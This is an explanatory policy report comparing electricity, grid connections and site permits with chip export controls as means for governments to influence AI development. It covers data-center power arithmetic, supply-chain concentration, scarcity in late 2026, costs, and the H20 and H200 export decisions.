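# Electricity and site access compared with chip export controls as leverage over AI

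## What the two levers are and how they can be compared

Large artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centers, which need advanced chips and a site with electricity to run them. A government that controls either input can try to influence who develops AI, where, and how fast. It can block chip exports, refuse a building permit or a grid connection, or grant approval with conditions.

The *chip lever* is the influence over AI that a government gains by licensing or refusing exports of advanced AI chips and the tools used to make them. The *energy lever* is the influence it gains by granting, limiting, cutting off or attaching conditions to a data center's electricity or its right to occupy a site. The United States has used the chip lever for years, chiefly against China. The case for an energy lever starts from the fact that a large data center is hard to hide and useless without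 power. The same is true of nearly any heavy industry, so this fact alone doesn't establish whether electricity gives a government the same kind of influence over AI as chips do.

### Chips, megawatts and a site

An accelerator is a specialized chip, such as a data-center graphics processing unit (GPU), that does most AI computation. Builders pack accelerators tightly because the chips must exchange data quickly. One standard cabinet, or rack, holds 72 of them, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. The electricity the chips use turns into heat, so the site needs cooling equipment. It also needs a substation and generators for outages.

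The amounts of power have grown quickly. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI now covers 96 AI data centers whose computing equipment has a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts (GW), or roughly 160 MW each. A site with 1 GW of total power, several times that average, makes a convenient example for comparing the levers. The number of accelerators it can run follows from a short formula:

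number of accelerators = site power ÷ (server power per accelerator × facility overhead)

Server power covers the accelerator and its share of the processors, memory and networking in the same machine, while facility overhead covers everything else on the site. If the two together came to 2 kilowatts (kW) per accelerator, a 1 GW site would hold 500,000 accelerators.

Current systems need more than 2 kW per accelerator. A rack of 72 NVIDIA Blackwell accelerators draws up to about 120 kW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025). NVIDIA says its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is in full production. It also holds 72 accelerators, and the trade site Hashrate Index lists it at about 190 or 230 kW, depending on the setting. To account for overhead, Epoch AI multiplies by 1.14 for management equipment and the switches between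 servers, and by 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses at peak load, for a total factor of about 1.6.

| System | Rack power | Server power per accelerator | Site power per accelerator | Accelerators at 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | 120 kW | 1.67 kW | 2.66 kW | about 376,000 |
| Vera Rubin, lower setting | 190 kW | 2.64 kW | 4.21 kW | about 237,000 |
| Vera Rubin, higher setting | 230 kW | 3.19 kW | 5.10 kW | about 196,000 |

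The Vera Rubin rows are less certain because they combine a secondary source for rack power with overheads that Epoch AI took largely from Blackwell designs. For the largest cloud companies, Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes an efficiency figure of 1.2 instead of 1.4, which would fit about 17% more accelerators into the same gigawatt.

Megawatts are a poor measure of *compute*, the amount of computation available for AI. NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin can train AI models with a quarter of the GPUs that Blackwell needs. If that claim holds, a 1 GW site that replaced Blackwell with Vera Rubin would house far fewer chips and do at least twice the training work on the same grid connection. If a government capped sites in megawatts, the cap would allow more compute with every generation of chips.

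The two inputs also differ in cost. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center typically has a capital cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, and computing hardware makes up about two thirds of that. Land, buildings and electrical works cost less, but the hardware cannot run without them.

### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In BIS's summary, whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, the destination, the end user and the end use.

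Under BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, an exporter of AI accelerators first finds the item's entry on the Commerce Control List and is responsible for classifying it correctly. Advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them have their own entries, 3A090 and 4A090, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists among the controlled items. The exporter then checks the country of final destination. Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), advanced GPUs needed a licence for about 40 countries. They also needed one anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so a sale to a Chinese company's European subsidiary required a licence.

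The remaining checks concern who will use the item and for what purpose. A prohibited end user or end use can block a sale even when the item is on no list. BIS (2026) has since extended its controls to remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network. If a licence is necessary, the exporter checks whether a licence exception, a standing permission for certain transactions, covers the sale. If none does, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence. BIS can attach terms to its approval, and breaching them is itself a violation.

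American law also covers some goods that never enter the United States. The EAR apply to foreign-made items that contain more than a set minimum of controlled US content, and to certain foreign-made items that are the direct product of US technology or software, or of a plant that depends on them. This matters for AI because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips.

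BIS licenses the transfer of accelerators. Resale abroad may need a further licence, and the buyer may have agreed to conditions. Once the accelerators are running in another country, BIS can enforce these legal obligations but cannot turn the accelerators off.

### How a site gets its power

A developer who wants 1 GW of electricity deals with several authorities and companies, often at the same time, and any of them can delay the project. Electricity has no single authority comparable to BIS, which administers the chip export controls.

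Developers usually obtain land and permits early in a data center project. Epoch AI lists air-quality, water and building permits among the typical local requirements in the United States. Even a data center that takes all its power from the grid needs an air-quality permit, because its diesel backup generators pollute when they run.

The developer also needs *interconnection*, which is the process of studying, agreeing on and building a large user's connection to the grid. The utility or grid operator studies whether existing lines and transformers can carry the new load without endangering supply to other customers. If they can't, the parties agree on what equipment to add, who pays for it and when the capacity will be ready. A supply contract then sets the price and terms of the electricity. It may allow *curtailment*, a temporary cut in the customer's power that is either agreed in advance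 or ordered during a shortage.

Some developers use *on-site generation*, which means they produce power at the data center and use it there without sending it through the public grid. Gas turbines are a common choice, and they also need an air permit. Epoch AI finds that even sites that start this way to open sooner almost always connect to the grid eventually.

The officials and engineers who review sites and power connections ordinarily ask how much power a site will draw, at what hours, and how it will affect neighbors and the grid, but not whose AI model will run there. Export licensing already considers the customer and the purpose. A government that wanted to use electricity to influence AI would have to add questions about both to a process that engineers and local planners designed for other ends, and find or create an authority competent to judge the answers.

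### Five tests

Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is unusually easy to govern because it has four properties. It is *detectable*, because a large AI cluster needs thousands of chips, a big building, cooling and a great deal of power. It is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, which is much harder with data or algorithms once someone has published them. It is *quantifiable*, because an inspector can count chips and measure their performance. Its *supply chain is concentrated*, with a handful of companies dominating key steps in making the chips. They rated compute high on all four properties, and data low on detectability and supply chain concentration.

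Electricity already plays a supporting role in this argument. Outsiders can detect a cluster partly by its power use, and disconnecting a chip from its power supply is the crudest way to exclude a user. But Sastry and colleagues compared compute with data, algorithms and human talent, not with electricity as a rival point of control. Their four properties distinguish compute less clearly from electricity, because both are physical. A gigawatt of demand is about as easy to detect as the chips that create it, and a meter measures it precisely.

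*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states exploit the hubs of international networks, the few points through which most traffic passes. A state with authority over a hub can monitor that traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It may also be able to penalize others for using the hub or cut them off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. A state can have one of these powers without the other. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had the jurisdiction and the institutions to do both. On the internet, the United States could require the central companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for requiring them to shut other countries out.

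Farrell and Newman also say their theory is unlikely to apply to commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure. Many companies can generate electricity, but it needs a network, and it reaches a large customer through particular wires and a particular substation. The operator of those wires may have very strong leverage over that site and none over a site on another continent. Advanced chips are closer to the international hubs the theory describes, although Farrell and Newman tested it on finance and the internet and offered only anecdotal evidence on supply chains.

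These two works yield five tests for comparing the levers. One is the number of suppliers, which differs from *scarcity*, a shortage at the current price. Power can be very scarce in a region with many generators, and such a shortage slows builders without letting any government choose which ones to slow. Another test is whether someone has both the legal authority and the practical means to withhold the input or take it back after delivery. A third is how much an observer can learn about how the input is used, since someone can see that a site consumes power without knowing what it computes.

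The remaining tests are substitutes and reach. A *chokepoint* in supply is a point that few actors control and that users cannot easily bypass, so the number of suppliers means little unless we also know what substitutes exist. *Reach* is the set of places and actors that a lever can affect. It depends on jurisdiction and is not one of the four properties of compute. A substation can score well on detection, exclusion and measurement but provide no leverage over a data center abroad.

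### Four purposes

How much each test matters depends on the government's goal. Much of the disagreement about energy as a lever seems to come from people with different goals in mind.

If the aim is to deny AI capability to a rival country, the most important consideration is whether a lever can affect data centers there. American authorities could refuse every new grid connection in Ohio without reducing the power supply of a 1 GW site in China. At most, they could stop the rival's companies from renting computing time in Ohio. Refusing to export chips directly affects the site in China, provided that the buyer cannot get comparable chips elsewhere.

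The comparison reverses when the goal is to impose safety conditions on developers, such as outside testing before they train a new model. An American company buying accelerators for a data center in Texas doesn't need an export licence, but it does need land, permits and power, and an authority could make any of them conditional. Violations are hard to observe, however. Several AI companies may share a 1 GW site, and the grid operator cannot tell from the site's load which of them has broken a promise. Cutting the supply would punish them all, so the threat is hard to believe for anything short of a grave breach.

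To slow data center construction, a government needs to control a step that few builders can avoid, but it generally doesn't need to distinguish between users. For domestic projects, that step may be interconnection, the process of connecting to the power grid. The drawback of restricting all users is *displacement*, the move of computing activity to another place after a government restricts it in one. Export controls can slow construction only outside the exporting country, and they may also push buyers there toward other suppliers.

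Stopping a facility in an emergency requires speed and control over equipment already installed. Refusing an export licence would stop the next shipment of accelerators but leave the 376,000 Blackwell chips at a finished 1 GW site running. The energy lever has its clearest advantage here, because electricity flows continuously and can be cut off at any time. Opening the breaker at the substation might still not shut the facility down. Epoch AI notes that developers often size backup generators to carry a data center's full peak load, although the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup capacity. An emergency order would have to cover those generators and any on-site turbines as well as the grid connection.

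## How few suppliers there are, and how scarce the input is

Every leading-edge accelerator depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and most are made in the factories of Taiwan's TSMC. No electricity supplier has a comparable position worldwide. But a data center buys its grid power from whoever owns the wires at its site, usually a single company. For a developer, power therefore becomes a concentrated input only once it has picked a site.

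### The chip supply chain

Chipmaking relies on lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes EUV machines, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). It makes few of them. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned about $4.59 billion from 17 EUV machines, or about $270 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The Dutch government licenses exports of the machines, and the United States also has some control over them because the machines contain American technology.

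The monopoly doesn't cover everything ASML sells. China accounted for 23% of its equipment sales that quarter, and those were older deep ultraviolet machines, a type that Nikon and Canon of Japan also make. Control over lithography also works slowly, because refusing to sell a machine today doesn't reduce chip output until the date the buyer would have started making chips with it.

TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9% and SMIC of China third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares include simple chips that many companies can make, so they probably understate TSMC's position in accelerators. China's three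 largest contract chipmakers together had 8.5%, down from a peak of about 9.7% in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They had expanded heavily in older kinds of chip, while most of the new demand was for advanced ones. Taiwan's government has direct authority over TSMC's exports, and Washington has indirect authority through its rules on foreign products made with American technology.

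An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all of it. SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to the Counterpoint Research figures in Asianet Newsable's *Samsung's HBM market share jumps to 33%*. (The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Shares can shift quickly. Samsung had 21% one quarter earlier, and SK hynix had 64% a year earlier. The two Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, together took 83% of the revenue that quarter, so South Korea has direct authority over far more HBM than the United States, where Micron is based.

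HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and China's CXMT has a foothold in the DRAM market. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) cites Counterpoint data showing that Samsung had 38% of all DRAM revenue in the third quarter, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% and CXMT 9%. CXMT's share was only 4% in the second quarter of 2025. Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to slip as the Korean companies ship more of the newest and most expensive HBM.

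Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory stacks on a common base, with connections too fine for an ordinary circuit board. TSMC leads here too, though Intel, Samsung and packaging specialists such as Taiwan's ASE also do this work. Chip design is mostly American. NVIDIA is the largest designer of accelerators, AMD competes with it directly, and Google and Amazon design their own. The US government can therefore regulate the main designers under its own law, even though most manufacturing happens elsewhere.

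The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use, makes these markets easier to compare. It is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

| Layer | Revenue shares | Index | Suppliers' home governments |
|---|---|---|---|
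| EUV machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 | Netherlands |
| Contract chipmaking, all types | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | about 5,300 | Taiwan, South Korea, China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | about 3,900 | South Korea, United States |
| All DRAM | Samsung 38%, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT 9% | about 2,800 | South Korea, United States, China |

An accelerator needs all of these inputs, and a buyer cannot replace a missing one with more of the others. Several governments could therefore each interrupt supply by withholding one input. To control the whole chain, the United States needs either their cooperation or legal authority over foreign companies.

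### The power supply chain

Electricity comes from many more sources than chips do. Power plants can run on gas, coal, uranium, water, wind or sunlight, and many countries produce the fuels. The United States alone has more than 10,000 power plants. Seven regional grid operators run the high-voltage networks that serve about two thirds of American demand, and utilities run the rest. Nearly 3,000 utilities, some private and some owned by towns or by their customers, deliver power locally. Federal and state regulators divide authority over this system, and other countries have their own regulators.

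The equipment market has fewer suppliers. A large site needs transformers to lower high-voltage power to a level its machines can use, and switchgear to isolate faults. GE Vernova, the energy company that General Electric spun off in 2024, makes both, as do Siemens Energy, Hitachi Energy and several Korean and Chinese manufacturers. dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026) reported that GE Vernova announced a further expansion in October 2026, the $9 billion purchase of Trench Group, which makes high-voltage equipment. Transformers can delay a project for a long time, but no company controls their supply the way ASML controls the supply of EUV machines.

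The local utility often has a monopoly on grid connections at a single site, which gives that market a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 10,000, the same as ASML's. The national figure is far below 1,000. Developers who are still choosing a site can approach many utilities, but once they have land, permits and a half-finished building in one county, they have to deal with the utility there.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of sites matters. Suppose each utility independently turns down a share *q* of large applicants, and a developer applies in *k* places:

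chance that every utility refuses = *q*^*k*

If each utility independently refused four applicants in five, a developer who applied to one would have a 20% chance of approval, and one who applied to ten would have an 89% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the Dutch government stops a chipmaker from buying an EUV machine, the chipmaker has no other supplier to ask.

The calculation overstates the developer's options in two ways. A small rural cooperative cannot serve a 1 GW load, which may be many times the demand of all its other customers, so far fewer than 3,000 utilities are realistic suppliers. Refusals also aren't independent, because neighboring utilities often share congested lines and generation shortages, and a state or national rule could make all of them refuse at once. The market has already created a chokepoint in chips, but a government that wanted one in electricity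 would have to create it by law.

### Gas turbines as a possible chokepoint

The heavy-duty gas turbine, the large main machine in a gas-fired power plant, is the strongest candidate for a worldwide chokepoint in energy. GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi of Japan dominate the market, and their factories have far more orders than they can fill soon.

GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract at the end of the second quarter of 2026, up from 100 GW three months earlier, and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The company has since said it expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year, according to dpa-AFX. Jaffe (2026), writing for the energy training company EUCI, put Siemens Energy's backlog at 69 GW and Mitsubishi's at 35 GW.

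The total is 220 GW, of which GE Vernova has 53%, Siemens Energy 31% and Mitsubishi 16%. The index for the three is about 4,000, roughly the same as for HBM. These shares of outstanding business are rougher than the revenue shares for chips, because GE Vernova's total includes reservations that are not yet firm orders, Mitsubishi's covers only its largest machines, and the sum leaves out smaller makers. Even with generous allowances for these problems, the turbine industry is concentrated.

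Gas turbines are also scarce. Buyers ordered about 103 GW of them worldwide in 2025, 72% more than the year before, according to a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and its partners that The Vanguard USA (2026) summarized. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, cited in the same article, put the average wait at almost five years in 2025, up from about two in 2021. Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) estimates that large turbines now take more than five years and smaller ones 18 to 36 months.

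The backlog and the waiting time give a rough idea of how much the factories produce. In a steady queue, the average wait equals the number of orders waiting divided by the rate of delivery. If 220 GW takes five years to clear, then:

220 GW ÷ 5 years = 44 GW a year

That is less than half of what buyers ordered in 2025. The estimate is crude, because some customers deliberately book dates years ahead and the queue is growing. GE Vernova's deliveries suggest a similar strain. According to Jaffe, it shipped 3 GW in the second quarter while signing 20 GW of orders and reservations. At 3 GW a quarter, it would need almost ten years to deliver 116 GW, so it can meet delivery dates in 2031 only by producing much faster. Wood Mackenzie expects waits to start falling by 2027 as new factories open, which would require output to grow by a larger percentage than the backlog.

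New turbine makers can't easily relieve the shortage because the tightest constraints are further up the supply chain. EPRI experts interviewed for Power Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030* identified rotor forgings and the blades for the hottest part of the turbine as the main bottlenecks. Few companies worldwide can make the large forgings, and many of those already supply several turbine makers. Some manufacturers have shipped large turbines without rotors or blades and installed them later at the power plant. A government with authority over the forging companies might have more influence over turbine output than one with authority over a single turbine maker.

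Turbine supply is concentrated and scarce, but restricting it is a poor way to influence AI because most buyers use turbines for other purposes. GE Vernova has about 100 customers for its gas equipment in 25 countries, and 20% of them are data center operators, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). A general cut in turbine exports would mostly hit utilities that supply homes, hospitals and factories. The comparable figure for accelerators is close to 100%, because the chips are made for AI and similar heavy computation.

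The 20% figure is a share of customers, not gigawatts, and it leaves out turbines that power companies buy to serve data centers. NextEra, a large American power company, has Japanese and Korean backing for 16.5 GW of gas generation aimed at AI data centers, according to The Vanguard USA. AI's real share of turbine demand may be well above a fifth. These indirect purchases also make turbines harder to use as leverage. An official who wanted to refuse turbines for AI would have to work out which of a utility's customers would eventually use the power, and the utility could connect different customers after the turbine arrived.

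Data centers also depend less on the largest turbines than the backlogs suggest. The EPRI experts told Power Magazine that data centers typically compete with utilities for turbines of 30 to 100 MW, not for the largest ones. Demand in that size range has attracted new manufacturers. Orders for turbines under 20 MW reached a record in 2025, and piston-engine plants are becoming more common. Worldwide orders are consistent with this. Noble counted 399 turbines totaling 58.2 GW in 2024 and 846 totaling 100.3 GW in 2025, so the average turbine ordered shrank from 146 MW to 119 MW. A 1 GW site could use a few dozen small machines instead of two or three very large ones, and some developers are turning to used turbines or converted jet engines.

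A country can also do without gas. China gets only a few percent of its electricity from gas and most from coal, so even a perfectly enforced turbine embargo by the United States, Germany and Japan would have little effect on a Chinese data center's power supply. The three turbine makers can delay many projects, but data centers can get power without them, while nobody can yet make the most advanced chips without ASML.

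### Which input was short in late 2026

Concentration tells a government how many companies it has to control. Scarcity determines whether controlling them changes anything soon. A site can run only as many accelerators as its scarcer input allows:

running accelerators = the smaller of (accelerators delivered) and (site power ÷ site power per accelerator)

A government can always make an input scarce by withholding enough of it, but if a site has more of that input than it can use, the government has to remove the surplus first. Suppose the owner of a 1 GW site with room for 376,000 Blackwell accelerators can get only 250,000. At 2.66 kW each, they draw 665 MW, so capping the site at 700 MW would have no effect. A 500 MW cap would leave 62,000 accelerators without power. If the owner instead has 250,000 accelerators and a 500 MW connection, refusing to license another 50,000 doesn't reduce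 what the site can compute, although it may stop the owner from replacing old chips with better ones.

The evidence of a memory shortage in late 2026 is very strong. Counterpoint put third-quarter DRAM revenue 369% above its level a year earlier (IT之家, 2026, *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期*). Higher prices explain most of the rise, since unit shipments grew only about 4% from the previous quarter. Counterpoint expects supply to stay tight because the main new factories won't start production until 2028. TrendForce expected contract prices for DRAM, including HBM, to rise another 15 to 20% in the fourth quarter (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said memory would be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and that customers had already contracted for more than 75% of the company's 2027 output (SBS, 2026,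 *마이크론, 2분기 D램 시장서 2위 SK하이닉스 '턱밑' 추격*).

The shortage extends beyond HBM because newer AI systems also use more ordinary memory. AI data centers used to have about four GPUs for every general-purpose processor, and Counterpoint now puts the ratio at two to one. Each general-purpose processor in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

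TSMC also had no spare capacity in the second quarter on its advanced 3- and 5-nanometre lines, which make processors for AI servers, according to The Tribune. ASML expects demand for its machines to exceed its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028, even though it has already announced a 30% increase in capacity for 2028, IBTimes Australia reported. Packaging was the best-known bottleneck for accelerators in 2023, but by late 2026 the clearest signs of shortage were in memory and in wafers from the most advanced lines.

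dpa-AFX reported in October that the grid and power plants in some American regions had reached their limits, and that some places had halted construction of new data centers. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to ServerNews.

Utilities ration grid connections mostly by waiting time, so the larger rise in memory prices doesn't show that memory was the tighter constraint. A utility that cannot connect a new site for four years doesn't auction the next opening to the highest bidder, so a severe shortage of grid capacity may barely affect the price of electricity. Some of the testimony also comes from interested parties. Mehrotra sells memory and GE Vernova sells turbines, and both benefit when customers believe they must order early. Buyers who fear a shortage may reserve more than they need, which makes the backlog larger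 than real demand.

In the last months of 2026, buyers of AI accelerators were still bidding up the memory that goes into new ones. If power were the main limit on AI computing worldwide, accelerators would pile up unused and that bidding would stop. This suggests that chip components limited how much computing capacity the world could add, while power limited where it could go and how soon a particular site could open. The inference is uncertain, because companies order chips well before their buildings are ready and some may be stockpiling, but it fits the structure of the two markets. Memory sells in one world market, so a shortage affects buyers everywhere, whereas northern Virginia can be short of power while another state or country has spare capacity.

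When chip factories are sold out, an exporter that cannot sell accelerators to a Chinese customer can sell them to someone else. Export controls then deny China the chips at little cost to the exporter, which makes them cheaper to sustain than they would be in a glut. But the total amount of AI computation in the world stays about the same. Similarly, when a government refuses one data center a place in a crowded grid connection queue, the next applicant moves up. To slow AI as a whole, a government has to leave the capacity unused and give up the revenue and tax base that would have come with it.

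### What power costs at a 1 GW site

A government might hope to discourage data centers by making their electricity expensive. The costs of a 1 GW site suggest that this would have little effect. At full load for a whole year, the site uses:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh)

At an illustrative $60 per MWh, the site's annual power bill is about $526 million. Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware accounts for about $20 billion of the site's $30 billion capital cost. If the owner writes the hardware off evenly over five years, depreciation comes to $4 billion a year, or 7.6 times the power bill. Depreciation would still be more than six times the bill if spread over six years, and almost 13 times if spread over three.

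By the same arithmetic, each accelerator in a Blackwell system costs about $10,600 a year in hardware depreciation and $1,400 in electricity, including its share of the surrounding servers and networking.

The other $10 billion pays for land, buildings, cooling and electrical works. Spread over 20 years, it adds $500 million a year. Leaving out staff, repairs and interest, the site costs about $5.03 billion a year to own and run, and electricity is about a tenth of that.

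| Price of electricity | Annual power bill | Total annual cost | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 per MWh | $0.53 billion | $5.03 billion | |
| $120 per MWh | $1.05 billion | $5.55 billion | 10% |
| $300 per MWh | $2.63 billion | $7.13 billion | 42% |

Doubling the price of power would raise the total cost by 10%, while doubling the price of computing hardware would raise it by 80%. Electricity would have to reach about $457 per MWh before power cost as much as hardware depreciation. An operator who expects a healthy profit can absorb a 10% increase in total cost or pass it on to customers. An ordinary increase in electricity rates is therefore a weak deterrent, although a high enough tax would stop construction and a much lower one might stop a barely profitable project.

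A developer who is refused a connection cannot solve the problem by paying a little more for each megawatt-hour. If the site is complete and the hardware is installed, each idle month costs $375 million in depreciation, enough to buy more than eight months of electricity at $60 per MWh. The loss is smaller if the refusal comes before the accelerators are installed, because the developer can send them to another site. The refusal may then end the project in that county without reducing the number of accelerators in use worldwide.

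The same figures show why data centers can outbid utilities for turbines. Noble reported that average prices had risen from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. At the higher price, 1 GW of gas generation costs $3 billion, before any spare units. That is a tenth of the cost of the data center, and the price increase adds only about 3% to that cost. Delay is a bigger problem than price. If the hardware arrived on the day its owner ordered small turbines, and the turbines took 36 months, the hardware would sit idle for three years of its five-year life.

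## Whether access can be withheld

An input with few suppliers is easier to withhold, but withholding it also requires legal authority and practical means. A government can *refuse* an applicant, *condition* access on accepting certain terms, *ration* it by limiting how much each applicant gets and how soon, or *disconnect* a user who already has access. The first three work for both chips and power, but disconnecting works far better for power.

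### Who can do what

| Act | Chips | Power or a site |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The exporting government denies a licence, or the importing government blocks the shipment | An agency or local government denies a permit, or a state freezes approvals |
| Condition | The exporting government attaches terms to a licence | Legislators and regulators set terms for connection, or a landowner sets terms in a lease |
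| Ration | The exporting government caps the volume | The grid operator allots capacity and decides who connects first |
| Disconnect | Only the operator or the authorities where the chips are | The utility or grid operator cuts the supply on grounds set by law or contract |

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse, condition or ration chip exports on broad national security and foreign policy grounds, but it can't switch off chips after delivery.

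The companies that can physically cut off a data center have much less discretion. An American utility with an exclusive territory generally has a *duty to serve*, meaning it must supply any customer there who meets its published terms. It can disconnect a customer for not paying or for endangering the network, but not because it considers the customer's AI model reckless. A government that wanted a utility to disconnect a data center for that reason would first have to create a legal ground through a statute, a regulator's order or an emergency power.

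Cutting large loads is technically routine. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's main grid operator, ordered cuts that reached about 20,000 MW. Authorities can also single out one kind of user, as Québec and Kazakhstan did when they cut power to cryptocurrency miners.

### A stock of chips and a flow of power

An accelerator is a durable good. Once its owner has installed it, it can compute for years with nothing more from the exporter than spare parts and software updates. Electricity is a flow, which the site uses as it arrives and has to keep receiving. The difference shows in how the number of working accelerators changes:

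accelerators next year = accelerators now − retirements + new deliveries

An embargo stops new deliveries but does not remove the chips a country already has. A country that imports all its accelerators, has bought the same number every year and retires each one after five years would lose about 0.4% of them in the first week of a complete embargo, 20% in the first year and all of them after five years.

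AI computing has been growing, which changes the result. If the country's purchases had doubled every year, it would have bought 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units over the last five years, or 31 in total. After a year without imports, it would retire only the oldest unit and keep 30, or 97% of its stock, but without the embargo it would have had 62. The embargo would therefore leave nearly every existing chip running, but the country would have less than half the computing capacity it would otherwise have had. Both examples exaggerate the long-run damage, since owners can run chips for more than five years and the country can buy or make substitutes.

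A freeze on new grid connections also stops additions, but more slowly, because data centers take years to build. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* reports that the research firm Modo Energy counted about 25 GW of data center projects under construction in Texas, 4.6 GW with permits, and 90 GW only announced or submitted for grid studies. A freeze that exempted projects under construction or with permits would let nearly 30 GW open. Even if a freeze stopped every new site, existing ones could replace old accelerators with better ones on the same connection.

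Disconnecting a site's electricity immediately affects the accelerators already there. If a 1 GW site with 376,000 Blackwell accelerators lost all its power, its owner would lose about $77 million in hardware depreciation every week. But the accelerators would still work, so if the disconnection order lasted, the owner could sell them or move them to another site with spare power.

| Measure | After one week | After one year | After five years |
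|---|---|---|---|
| Chip embargo on a country that imports all its accelerators | Almost every chip still runs | 80 to 97% of the chips still run, but the stock has stopped growing | Most of the original chips are retired or obsolete |
| Freeze on new grid connections | No running site is affected | Exempt projects under construction keep opening | Few new grid-connected sites open, but old sites hold newer chips |
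| Disconnection of one 1 GW site | All 376,000 accelerators stop, unless the site makes its own power | The owner has had time to move the accelerators | The accelerators are near the end of their useful life, wherever they are |

Cutting off a site's electricity is the quickest way to stop it, while a chip embargo does more over several years to limit how much computing a whole country can do.

Changes to the chips could narrow this difference. A location check would show roughly where a chip is, which would help an exporter detect *diversion*, the movement of controlled chips to an unauthorized user or country. Stopping the chip from working would take a remote disabling function, which could, for example, require the chip to receive a new authorization every few months. The exporter would then control something closer to a flow. But an attacker who gained control of the function could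 shut down many data centers at once.

The published US conditions for selling NVIDIA's H200 accelerators to China require neither feature. Chinese officials reportedly worried anyway that the H200s might have hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through US territory on the way (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*). A known off-switch would presumably make Chinese buyers more reluctant.

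### The reversals on H20 and H200

NVIDIA designed the H20, a less powerful accelerator, to comply with earlier US limits on sales to China. In April 2025, the US government began requiring licences for it too, and NVIDIA disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the controls, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The government cleared the H20 for sale again that summer.

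In December 2025, after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. Eight months earlier, the government had restricted the H20, a deliberately weakened chip. The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026).

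BIS put the new policy into a rule in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would deny such applications, and it now reviewed them case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms:

- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- A company could send China and Macau at most half as many chips as it supplied to users in the United States.
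- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips' performance and security.
- Eligible chips entering the United States on their way to China faced a 25% tariff.

The listed terms both set conditions on exports and ration them. For example, if NVIDIA shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. The government had restricted the chips because they could support advanced AI development and military uses. It did not cite AI safety as a reason for imposing or relaxing the controls, and none of the terms required a Chinese developer to test its models for dangerous behavior.

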